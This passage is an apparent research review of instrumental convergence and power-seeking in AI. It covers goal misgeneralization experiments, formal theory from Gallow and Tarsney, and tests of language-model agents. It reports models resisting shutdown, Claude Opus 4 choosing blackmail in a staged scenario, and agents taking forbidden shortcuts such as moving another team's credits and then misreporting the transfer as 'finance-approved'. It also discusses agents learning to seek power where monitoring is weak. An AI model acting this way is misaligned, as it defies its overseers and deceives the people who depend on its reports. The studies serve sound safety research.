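Now suppose both estimates have reached 1 and the depot empties the lockers. On the next run, the estimate for the locker falls to 0.5, but the estimate for the key stays at 1, because the robot updated the key's estimate before finding the locker empty. The key's estimate falls to 0.75 and then 0.5 over the next two runs. A robot that keeps learning will therefore stop valuing keys after a short delay. If its designers had already stopped its training, nothing would lower the estimate, and the robot would keep collecting keys.

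This robot may pursue keys just because its estimate of their usefulness is out of date, not because it wants them for their own sake. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, suggest a strict definition on which a network has a goal only if it pursues that goal even when doing so isn't useful for anything else. By that standard, keys are a final goal for the robot that has stopped learning. Allport's banker meets a more demanding standard, because he still longs for the sea after learning that he doesn't need it. Designers could correct an out-of-date estimate with a little more training, but that might not remove a motive like the banker's.

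Modern agents use neural networks, which estimate a situation's value from its features instead of storing a separate number for each situation. If every key in training opened something, the features "there is a key nearby" and "there is a useful key nearby" predict reward equally well. The network may learn the first feature, especially if that feature is simpler.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found direct evidence of misplaced value in CoinRun, the game in which agents ran past a coin to the end of the level. Their agent had a "critic", which estimated the value of each situation, and an "actor", which chose the moves. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, where the coin used to be, than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

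The critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the final wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. So the actor didn't simply go wherever the critic's estimate was highest. Learned value can explain how a means becomes attractive, but it doesn't reliably predict exactly what a trained agent will pursue.

### Surplus keys and unneeded shields

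The end of a level is only a cue for reward. In another experiment, Keys and Chests, first published in 2021, Langosco and colleagues studied something the agent needed to earn its reward. The agent moved through a maze, picking up keys and using one to open each chest. It earned a reward for each chest and nothing for the keys. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so each key let the agent open one more chest.

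The researchers then reversed the ratio, so that half of the keys were useless. The agent routinely made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, which delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the row of keys at the top of the screen, which showed what it was already carrying. This suggests that the sight of a key attracted the agent, whether or not the key could open anything.

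Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it came across them more often than it received rewards, which made them easier to learn from. They also cite earlier work showing that an agent with limited experience or computing power can do better at its real task if its designers train it to pursue a substitute goal. An agent can therefore benefit from wanting a means for its own sake, as long as the means remains useful.

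An agent might also collect keys by following a fixed routine. Langosco and colleagues proposed a test of whether a path better fits an agent pursuing a goal or one following a simple set of reactions. In a small grid, they constructed a path that led efficiently to a goal's old location, and the test put the probability that it was goal-directed above 99.9%. For a path that wandered mostly at random, the probability was about 7%. The method quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and they didn't apply it to the agent that collected keys. That agent found keys in mazes it had never seen, which a memorized route could not explain.

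In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied a means that is closer to power, because it gave protection. Their agent moved around a grid that started with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gained a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster caught it without a shield. If it had a shield, the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster. Shields earned no points. The best strategy was to focus on shields while there were monsters and on apples afterwards.

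The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them for 200 steps. Monsters were almost always around in the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely saw a situation in which shields were useless. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

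More practice on short episodes would probably not have helped. All the agents trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time their performance had stopped improving. The agents with the shortest training also made their own shields useless by destroying the monsters. An agent that succeeds in gathering power could similarly reach a position more secure than any it encountered in training.

Continued learning can correct such a mistake, but perhaps only after the agent has done damage. Shah and colleagues trained another agent to chop trees and let it keep learning throughout. The trees grew back faster when more of them were left standing. While the agent was still clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so it became good enough to cut down nearly every tree. It then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers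 changed the rules so that trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, the agent never recovered.

A similar effect appeared in a language model without training by reward. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which a computer asked for the values of two unknown letters and then evaluated an expression. When they gave Gopher an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model asked what 6 was before answering. Asking had been a means of getting information, but the model still asked when it had nothing to find out. Copying the form of the examples explains this at least as well as a desire for information does.

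Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce this kind of failure. The experiments therefore show that an agent can keep pursuing a means after that means has stopped being useful, but they give little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Looking for cases where the means is useless

The longer episodes helped because they included situations without monsters. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many such situations training needs, using a new version of Keys and Chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so almost every key was useful. The rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of levels with surplus keys, then tested the agents on levels of that kind.

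With ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, agents overvalued keys unless at least about 10% of the levels had more keys than needed. The share needed depends on the task. In a simpler maze, where an agent could confuse finding cheese with finding a dish, 1% was enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that agents improved greatly when only 2% of levels had a coin in a random place.

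Rare cases may have little effect on what an agent learns. Suppose the delivery robot has learned always to make three upgrades, so it completes 8 deliveries instead of 16 when the depot's limit applies. If a share s of its training shifts have that limit, the habit loses it 8s deliveries per shift on average. At s = 1%, the loss is only 0.08 deliveries per shift, so small that training may never correct the habit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved more generally that an agent pursuing the wrong goal can still score close to the best possible average in training if the cases that distinguish that goal from the right one are rare enough.

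They propose training for the worst case. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score minus its own score. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent then trains on those. For the robot, the adversary would pick shifts with the limit, which would raise the robot's average shortfall from 0.08 deliveries to 8. The researchers proved that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, its score on any mix of the same levels will be within that margin of the best possible score. The proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the level and that the adversary can choose any level.

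In practice, the results depended heavily on how well the adversary could measure regret. The best version could make altered copies of levels and had access to the highest possible score on each. Agents trained with it handled surplus keys well at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Designers rarely know the highest possible score on a real task. When the adversary had to use the highest score any agent had achieved so far on the level, the method did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Agents seldom did well by chance on levels with only three chests, so the adversary underestimated regret there. If the robot had never made more than 8 deliveries on a shift with the limit, such an adversary would estimate its regret as 0, although 16 deliveries were possible.

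The adversary also needs a way to find levels that reveal which goal the agent has learned. When training included no levels with surplus keys, most versions of the adversary could not create any. A version that could change the numbers of keys and chests solved the problem even then, but this required someone to make those numbers adjustable first, and the reward had to be correct on the new levels. Training also needs to include both kinds of level, because agents trained only with surplus keys did badly when keys were scarce.

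### From keys to power

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, applies the same idea to power. It uses the word "intrinsification" for when something first wanted as a means comes to be wanted for its own sake. Its main example is money, which people aren't born wanting. Experiments suggest that receiving money can activate the brain's reward system the way pleasant tastes or smells do. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if an AI agent repeatedly found that gaining power went along with completing its tasks, it might come to want power in general, beyond the forms its tasks required.

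The paper describes its discussion of changing goals as its most speculative part, and the evidence from brain scans does little to settle whether people want money for its own sake. The brain might respond to money because money predicts other pleasures, just as the robot's estimate for a key predicts a parcel. Someone who lost all interest in a currency on hearing that it had become worthless would never have wanted it for its own sake.

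Ngo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering how networks learn. They expect that the more consistently a goal correlates with reward, the more likely a network is to learn it. Many real tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring them. They add that this is no coincidence, because whatever helps with many tasks in training will probably help with many tasks later. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem assumed that all the goals that fit an agent's training are equally likely. If Ngo and colleagues are right, some are likelier than others, and those that involve gaining resources may be among the likelier ones.

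The correlation with reward doesn't have to be perfect. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze where the cheese was always in the same corner, and the agents learned to head for that corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agents still used the location as a guide until the region was quite large. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a network could also learn a goal together with a few narrow exceptions.

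Ngo and colleagues warn that punishing an agent for seeking power could teach it to do so discreetly. Suppose a robot can make 4 extra deliveries by taking another robot's charging slot, but loses the equivalent of 10 deliveries if its supervisors catch it. If they catch it nine times out of ten during the day, taking the slot loses it 5 deliveries on average. If they catch it only one time in ten at night, it gains 3 on average, so training discourages the theft during the day and reinforces it at night. This can happen whether the robot wants the slot as a means or as an end.

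The experiments with keys and shields don't show that training produces a general desire for power. Keys all look much the same, whereas power can take the form of money, passwords, spare parts or influence over people. An agent could become attached to each of these separately and still have no interest in a new source of power. The agent that collected surplus keys showed no sign of wanting anything else that would have made it more capable.

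For a broader desire to form, an agent would probably need to gain many different kinds of ability in training and usually be rewarded after doing so. Its network would also need to represent what these abilities have in common, and this representation would have to influence the agent's choices. This is possible in principle. Ngo and colleagues point out that InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French, so it seems to have learned something more general than its training required. They also suggest that networks may be more likely to learn goals with fewer restrictions because these are simpler to represent. For example, "gain resources" might be easier to learn than "gain resources when the task needs them".

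Training would also have to include few cases in which extra ability was useless. This condition may be harder to meet, because gathering resources takes time. A typical programming task ends when the program works, and an agent that pauses to get more computing power than it needs will finish later or not at all. Ngo and colleagues accept that training on a wider range of tasks would remove many misleading correlations, though they expect some to remain. The risk seems highest where training always stops before extra resources lose their value, as it did for the agents with 25-step episodes. For instance, designers might train an agent to run a company only through the first few years of growth, when more money always helps.

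One way to test for a general desire for ability would be to train an agent on tasks that need keys, money, passwords and tools, then offer it a new kind of means that is plainly useless for its current task. The agent would take it if it valued ability in general, and ignore it if it only valued each of those four things separately. The agent would have to understand what the new means could do, and also that the current task didn't need it, or it might take it just in case. None of the experiments described here included such a test.

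Even an agent that wanted power for its own sake might not want it very much. To use Thorstad's example, Mill's lover of money might not rob a bank, let alone seek control of the world. The agents that hoarded shields still collected apples, and their behaviour fell between the ideal strategy and always preferring shields. Similarly, under the depot's limit, the delivery robot spent all day upgrading when the bonus was 5 but not when it was 3.

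Varied training mainly reduces the desire for power as an end in itself. A robot trained on many kinds of shift does best if it works out when an upgrade is worthwhile, so training will tend to replace a fixed liking for upgrades with that calculation. But the robot will also get better at recognizing when more speed, money or access would help, and it will have a reason to take them unless its training or its other goals discourage this.

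## What can be predicted when an agent's goals are unknown: work from 2023

Developers can train an agent without knowing exactly which goals it ends up with. In *Instrumental Divergence*, which he drafted in 2023 and published in 2024, Gallow asks what developers could still predict if they knew nothing about the agent's goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and works out which choices would be rational for it. He assumes for the sake of argument that such a machine would have desires, and that training it for a task wouldn't make it more likely to want to do that task.

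In his model, the agent assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, measuring how well that world would satisfy its desires. We don't know these numbers, so we treat each as a random draw. The draws are independent, and each comes from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average. A description of a world includes the agent's choice, so the agent can care about how it reached a result as well as the result itself. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value.

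If the agent has only two actions, we can't predict which it will choose, because each is equally likely to be the better one. With n actions, Gallow calls an action convergent, in a very weak sense, if the chance that the agent picks it is above 1/n. He found three biases of this kind.

### Certainty, stable desires and later choices

The agent is biased towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose a robot reaches a crossroads. The north road leads to one known place, and the east and west roads each lead to one of two places, at even odds. All five places are different. The robot's desire for each place is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the value of the north road has the same standard deviation. The value of the east or west road is an average of two draws, which partly cancel out, so its standard deviation is 0.71. A wider spread makes extreme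 values more common, so the north road is the best of the three about 37% of the time, against 32% for each of the others, and it is also the worst about 37% of the time.

Gallow proved that, when desires are normally distributed, an action becomes more likely to be best as its result becomes more certain. He also found that each of n actions has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best, however uncertain its result. With three actions, this minimum is 25%. If the east and west roads each led to one of a thousand places, each would be best close to 25% of the time, and the north road would be best about 49% of the time.

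A second bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose the robot will later choose between parcels and litter. Until then, it can keep its desires or accept a change that will make it choose parcels. There are three possible results: it keeps its desires and delivers parcels, keeps them and collects litter, or changes them and delivers parcels. If the values of these results are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be highest, so the robot keeps its desires two thirds of the time. With ten jobs to choose from, it would keep them ten times out of eleven. Some agents are exceptions, for example one whose only aim is to press a button that happens to change its aims. The result also assumes that the robot judges the change by its present desires, so it doesn't refute the claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can drop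 a goal without being irrational.

The third bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose the robot is offered a different prize on each of five days. Each day it can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait, but on the fifth day it must take that day's prize. The first prize has a one in five chance of being the best, so the robot has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day. The same bias appears whether an agent commits to a complete plan at the start or decides each day by predicting what it will do later.

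Getting more choices can mean risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With at most three rounds, it can plan to play zero, one, two or three times. If the agent were equally likely to choose each of these four plans, it would play at least once 75% of the time and die about 22% of the time. It is biased towards playing because the safe option ends the game. An agent that expected many more choices after taking the safe option would be biased towards safety.

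Gallow found no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. Enhancement may even leave more to chance, because an agent can't easily foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer. He concluded that the biases he did find give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. A bias can make one choice more likely than another while both remain very unlikely. For example, people who pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will almost certainly pick neither. It is also unclear whether the biases favour getting rid of people. A world without people might be more predictable, but the result of a plan to remove them would depend on how they fought back.

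### Do similar outcomes have similar value?

A reader of Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, posted online in 2023, objected that none of its models included an action like gathering resources or improving technology. Gallow had shown that any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. But most of the best plans might still begin with the same step, which is what the instrumental convergence thesis is about. The reader suggested a model with a million steps, in which an agent can either make small changes to the world or first improve its technology and then make larger ones.

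Gallow replied that he wanted results about every decision, and that he didn't know what would happen in this one. There are more plans that begin by gaining power, which counts in their favour, but they are also less predictable, which counts against them. The reader answered that making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of actions the same after the improvement would remove both effects.

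The disagreement is easier to locate in a smaller version of the reader's model, where a robot stands at address 0 on a long street and has four turns. On each turn, it can go left, go right or stay put. On the first turn only, it can instead install an upgrade that makes each later move cover three addresses rather than one. Each first action leaves 27 ways to continue, so there are 108 complete plans. Whether the upgrade is worthwhile depends on what kind of desires the robot might have.

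| The robot's desires | Chance that upgrading is strictly better |
|---|---|
| An independent desire about each of the 108 plans | 25% |
| An independent desire about each final address | 31% |
| To finish as near as possible to a favourite address, which is equally likely to be any from −100 to 100 | 95% |

Gallow's assumptions correspond to the first row, where an upgrade is no more likely to be best than any other first step. The upgraded robot can go further, but this doesn't help if its desire for address 9 is unrelated to its desire for address 10. Other readers of *Instrumental Convergence?* also criticized the assumption that such desires are unrelated, since worlds with a lot in common should usually have similar value.

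The objection weakens the conclusion he drew from his theorems, though not the theorems themselves. He found no bias towards technology partly because he assumed desires with no structure, and most goals that people would give a machine have structure. A robot satisfied with 16 deliveries will normally prefer 15 to 2. However, anyone who assumes structure is no longer ignorant of the agent's goals, and whether they find a bias depends on which structure they assume. For example, if the favourite address were always within four of the starting point, upgrading would never be strictly better.

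### Power as a range of possible results

Tarsney thought the thesis held more truth than Gallow allowed. In June 2025 he published a framework for agents that maximize expected utility over a finite set of final outcomes. He assumes that swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely assignment of utilities, that no assignment is ruled out in advance, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. He doesn't require the utilities to be independent.

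An agent's choice of strategy determines how likely each outcome is. Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery, and an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution of utilities that meets his conditions. The strength of the convergence depends on how "a wider range" is defined.

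| A position has more power if its range of lotteries | Convergence |
|---|---|
| includes the other position's range and something more | Strict |
| includes the other range with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
| includes a copy of the other range with the outcomes relabelled, and something more | Weak |
| includes a relabelled copy with room to spare in every direction | Strict |

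The second definition can rank having one vote against having two in the following example. Suppose the depot will assign the robot to parcels, litter or patrol. With one vote, the robot can give a job of its choice a 60% chance and each of the others 20%. A second vote changes these chances to 80% and 10%. If the robot's favourite job is worth 1, its least favourite 0 and the third job m, then one vote is worth 0.6 + 0.2m and two votes are worth 0.8 + 0.1m, which is at least 0.1 more. Every robot that isn't indifferent between all three jobs therefore wants the second vote, so we can predict its choice without knowing which job it prefers.

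The robot would even risk being left with its least favourite job to get the second vote. It should try as long as the chance of that outcome is below 25% when m is 0, or 11% when m is 1.

Under the first definition, some agents don't benefit from having more options. Suppose a robot can choose between a position that lets it pick parcels or litter and one that also lets it pick patrol. Only a robot that likes patrol best gains from the wider choice. If the others decide by tossing a coin, a robot selected at random takes the wider choice two thirds of the time.

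These definitions support some of the goals for which Gallow found no bias. An agent that survives can always do nothing. If doing nothing has the same result as no longer existing, survival keeps every lottery that destruction would give the agent and normally adds others. Information that an agent can get without giving anything up can't narrow its range of lotteries either, because the agent can ignore it. Gallow and Tarsney disagree here because Gallow's agent can care about the difference between doing nothing and not existing, while Tarsney sets such differences aside as an idealization.

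Most real choices involve giving something up, and the first two definitions often don't apply to such choices. The delivery robot's first upgrade is an example, where the outcomes are the number of parcels it delivers. On a ten-hour shift, the upgraded robot can deliver any number up to 16, including every total it could have reached without the upgrade. On a three-hour shift, it can deliver at most 2, whereas without the upgrade it could have delivered 3.

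Relabelling lets the other two definitions compare more positions, but it ignores which outcomes resemble each other. The robot on the long street can reach nine addresses without the upgrade and seven with it, so by the third definition it has more power if it doesn't upgrade. That doesn't help much in predicting what a robot will do if it wants to be near a favourite address. Tarsney's conditions exclude such a robot, because swapping the values of two distant addresses would give it a different kind of goal.

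### Why power can't rank every pair

Even with relabelling, many pairs of positions cannot be ranked. Suppose there are now four possible jobs. A veto lets the robot rule out one job, and the depot then picks from the other three at random. A recommendation gives one job of the robot's choice a 1/2 chance and each of the others 1/6. Neither range of lotteries includes the other, however one relabels the jobs, and which position is better depends on how the robot values the jobs.

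| Values of the four jobs | Veto | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A robot that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one bad job, so it prefers the veto. A robot that is hard to please prefers the recommendation, and one with evenly spaced values is indifferent. To predict which position a random robot will choose, we need to know how common each type is. Tarsney used a pair of positions like these to prove that no ranking of every possible position can be weakly convergent and also strictly convergent wherever it puts one position above another. For example, averaging an agent's power over all the events it might want to bring about gives a complete ranking, but that ranking won't reliably predict what the agent chooses.

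Predictions about an agent's choice improve when one of the options is close to absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Suppose the robot could pick any job and have a 97% chance of getting it, with a 1% chance of getting each of the others. This ability would be worth 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 to the three robots in the table. To have it instead of a veto, the third robot would accept up to a 66% chance of ending up with a job it doesn't want. Only the first robot would prefer the veto, by 0.01.

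Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It is much less informative about agents in a world like the present one, where even the strongest can't hope for that much, and where seeking power is risky and may rule out other things they want, such as a quiet life. Power in his sense also doesn't always come at someone else's expense. If friends are ordering pizza and each would accept any topping another suggests, they all have absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't give way.

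### How much is enough?

An agent can have a use for more resources without having a use for a great many. Sharadin bases an argument against the instrumental convergence thesis on this point. He starts with what it means for an action to promote a goal, and concludes that an action does so only by comparison with some other action. He rejects the natural definition, that the action makes success more likely than doing nothing would, because sometimes doing nothing brings success, as when a job applicant is certain to get an offer unless they pester the employer.

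The claim that an action promotes almost any goal can sound alarming but be harmless, depending on what the action is compared with. Almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by eating people than by eating poison. This is no reason to fear Brett, because he will hardly ever have to choose between the two. Likewise, acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal better than acquiring none, but few agents will have only those two options. It would be more worrying if extreme amounts were better than moderate ones for almost every goal, but Sharadin argues that they aren't. For someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop, a million dollars is no more useful than one dollar.

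This claim is slightly too strong, because the shop might have raised its prices. But when extra resources barely raise the chance of success, as with Bostrom's machine that kept checking its 32 paperclips, even a little effort or risk outweighs the gain.

Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like one in which the goal is achieved. This account doesn't help Bostrom either, because another million dollars doesn't make the world more like one in which Sharadin has his gum.

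Defenders of the thesis can reply that more resources always help with some goals. Bostrom's example is calculating the digits of pi. The delivery robot has such a goal if it wants to deliver as many parcels as possible and the supply is endless. If it can also repeat its upgrade, it does best on a 100-hour shift by upgrading for 96 hours and delivering for the last four.

One of Sharadin's two answers is that Bostrom would have to show that open-ended goals make up most of the goals an agent might have. This is a fair reply to a claim about almost all possible goals, but it is less reassuring about the machines people build, since users already give agents open-ended objectives such as "make money".

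The other answer is that having extreme resources may be useful even when pursuing them is a mistake, because the pursuit is harder and can fail more badly. Suppose the robot has 100 hours left and can make one upgrade, which might destroy it. The upgrade is worthwhile if the chance of destruction is below 49%. So risk can hold back an agent with an open-ended goal, but only if the risk is substantial. This answer gives no reason to expect restraint where more resources are easy and safe to get.

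### Knowing an agent's goals roughly

Designers and owners usually know something about what an agent wants. Suppose the depot's owner knows that the robot wants to deliver parcels, but not how many would satisfy it. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it wants to deliver 10, a 50% chance that it wants to deliver 16 and a 30% chance that it wants to deliver as many as possible. On a ten-hour shift with endless parcels, it would need no upgrades in the first case, one in the second and three in the third. If it never takes more than it needs, she should put the chance of a first upgrade at 80%, but the chance of a third at only 30%. She can be fairly confident that the robot will want some extra ability, but how much depends on a detail of its goal that she doesn't know.

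She may also know something about what the robot dislikes. Tarsney suggests that, to someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to seeking power is as likely as an attraction to it. Training can make either more likely, so Thorstad's objection to the symmetry theorems also applies to random agents. The objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them.

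Even if the owner knows how strongly the robot dislikes an action, her prediction depends on how much the robot could gain from it. If the robot dislikes stealing as much as losing eight deliveries, it wouldn't steal parts that allowed six more, but it would seize the upgrade station if that allowed 600 more and carried little risk. A robot that would never steal would also leave the parts alone, so the owner can't tell from this whether hers would steal for a large enough gain.

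## How often language model agents seek resources and control unasked

The depot's owner can't tell from her robot's goals alone whether it would steal for a large enough gain, but she could give it an opportunity and see what it does. Researchers have run tests like this on language model agents. The tests can show that an agent is able to take resources or control nobody gave it, that it tends to take them, or why it does. Ability is the easiest to demonstrate, but it reveals little about the agent's tendencies or motives.

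Suppose the robot takes parts from another robot. If the owner told it to, she learns only that it can. If it does so on 5 of 100 shifts when nobody asked, she learns how strong the tendency is on shifts like those. To find the reason, she has to change one thing at a time. If the robot misunderstood a rule, a clearer rule should stop it. If it takes parts to deliver more parcels, it should stop once extra speed is useless. If it wants parts for their own sake, it should keep taking them in either case. Empowerment estimates like those of Song and colleagues can help show that an agent has gained access to something, but not why the agent wanted it.

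### Objections to the early tests

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that much of the early research couldn't support strong claims about what AI systems tend to do. They compared tests for "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but researchers hadn't worked out how often such combinations would turn up by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every session with his own chimpanzee, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting its signs.

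Some evidence about AI has similar weaknesses. According to a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a person online and lied to them to get past a test meant to keep out machines. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested hiring someone and did the browsing for the model.

Many tests also ask a model to play a part in an invented story. In one, the model is a company's assistant and can protect its objective by blackmailing an employee about an affair. The researchers acknowledged that the story ruled out other ways to meet the objective and put strong pressure on the model. The result shows that a model can choose blackmail in such a story, but not how often it would do so in ordinary work.

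In other tests, researchers gave models conflicting instructions, telling them to complete a series of maths problems and, partway through, to let themselves be shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues compare such conflicts to telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between the two. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a later analysis which found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of the interference. They probably don't explain all of it, because *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that stronger instructions to allow shutdown reduced the interference in most models but didn't end it.

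Artificial tests can also make a model look safer than it is. In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of samples where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of samples where it stated that it was being tested. The researchers didn't control what the model stated, so the two sets of samples may have differed in other ways. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the model chose blackmail only because it thought the scenario was fictional.

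Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated how well each study measured the behaviour, how much of it the study covered, and how far the results would apply to real use. No study rated well on the last criterion. They judged the case for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean the risk is unlikely. They also warned that realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviour may be impossible to run responsibly.

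### Ordinary work with a shortcut available

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by giving agents seven tasks that resembled ordinary office work. These included dealing with a shortfall in a computing budget, rolling out new software, and finishing an analysis before a machine was due to be retired. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving another team's credits, using someone else's account, or overriding a control. The instructions didn't mention the shortcut, so agents had to find it among the files and tools. A program then checked the state of the system to determine whether the agent had used the shortcut, regardless of what the agent reported.

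Some of the shortcuts, such as gaining resources or resisting shutdown, are standard examples of instrumental convergence, while others are only related to it. Ten models attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
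| The same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| The same as the first, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Success is critical and the agent faces permanent termination | 3 | 1.4% |
| The rule about the shortcut is vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, a rise of 15.7 percentage points over the first condition. Agents then had to choose between breaking a rule and leaving the task unfinished. In one such run, an agent using GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short after trying the approved measures. It took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete.

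Raising the stakes made no clear difference. Neither did monitoring, although with so few cases a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

The overall rate of 5.1% combines very different situations. In 18 of the 86 cases, the agent was allowed to take the shortcut. Under the other six conditions, where the rule was either clear or vague, agents took it in 68 of 1,260 runs (5.4%). Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of the 86 cases (66.3%). The eight models from other developers averaged 2.2%, and two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, never took the shortcut. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the cases. The model and the task are therefore more useful than the overall rate for predicting what an agent will do.

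Even a low rate can matter when agents do many jobs. At the rate in the first row, a company that ran 1,000 such jobs would expect about 19 forbidden shortcuts. It would expect fewer from typical jobs, since the researchers chose tasks that offered a shortcut.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues audited the 86 cases with the help of other language models, and the audit supported classifying 83 of them as shortcuts towards the assigned task. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the official route first. In 69, it had opened the relevant policy or a document that mentioned the limits before it acted. Some agents then gave a false account of what they had done. One described an unauthorized transfer as "finance-approved". This may have been deliberate deception or a careless summary.

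The researchers also repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most cases. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A general reminder to report obstacles reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did a specific rule in the instructions and an approved way to report that the task was blocked. The samples are small, but the drop suggests that many of the original violations didn't come from a strong attachment to finishing the task by any means.

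Other research has also found low rates in realistic settings. In a study published in March 2026, Mia Hopman and colleagues looked for agents that protected themselves, gathered resources or guarded their goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that the rates were low but highly sensitive to added sentences encouraging the agent to act independently. The two studies counted different behaviours, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

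### Useful and useless shortcuts

The two conditions in which agents were allowed to take the shortcut provide the best evidence about motive. Agents took it in 17 of 210 runs when it would help with the task, but in only 1 of 210 when it wouldn't. This comparison is much like the experiment with surplus keys, in which an agent made detours for keys that opened nothing, but the language model agents showed little sign of a similar attachment to credits, accounts or control.

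The result is also evidence that the agents don't have a general habit of stockpiling, because an agent that gathered resources in case they became useful later would have taken them in both conditions. The simplest explanation is that the agents took the shortcut because it helped them do the job.

The comparison used only 21 runs per model in each condition. A model with a 5% chance of taking a useless shortcut on any run would still have about a one in three chance of never taking it in 21 runs. The study also had no condition in which the shortcut was both forbidden and useless, so it can't show whether the agents that broke rules would have stopped if they had nothing to gain.

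This evidence also does not test all of Bostrom's thesis, which is about agents with very different final goals. Each agent worked on a short, assigned task. An agent that moves credits to fix today's budget shows that it will use a resource as a means, but not that it would want credits for most of the goals it might have, or that it would still want them later.

### One model at sixteen stages of training

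Reinforcement learning trains a model to get results, so it might strengthen an agent's interest in power. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) examined this possibility in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* by testing 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from different stages of training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally from reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check, such as solutions to maths and coding problems.

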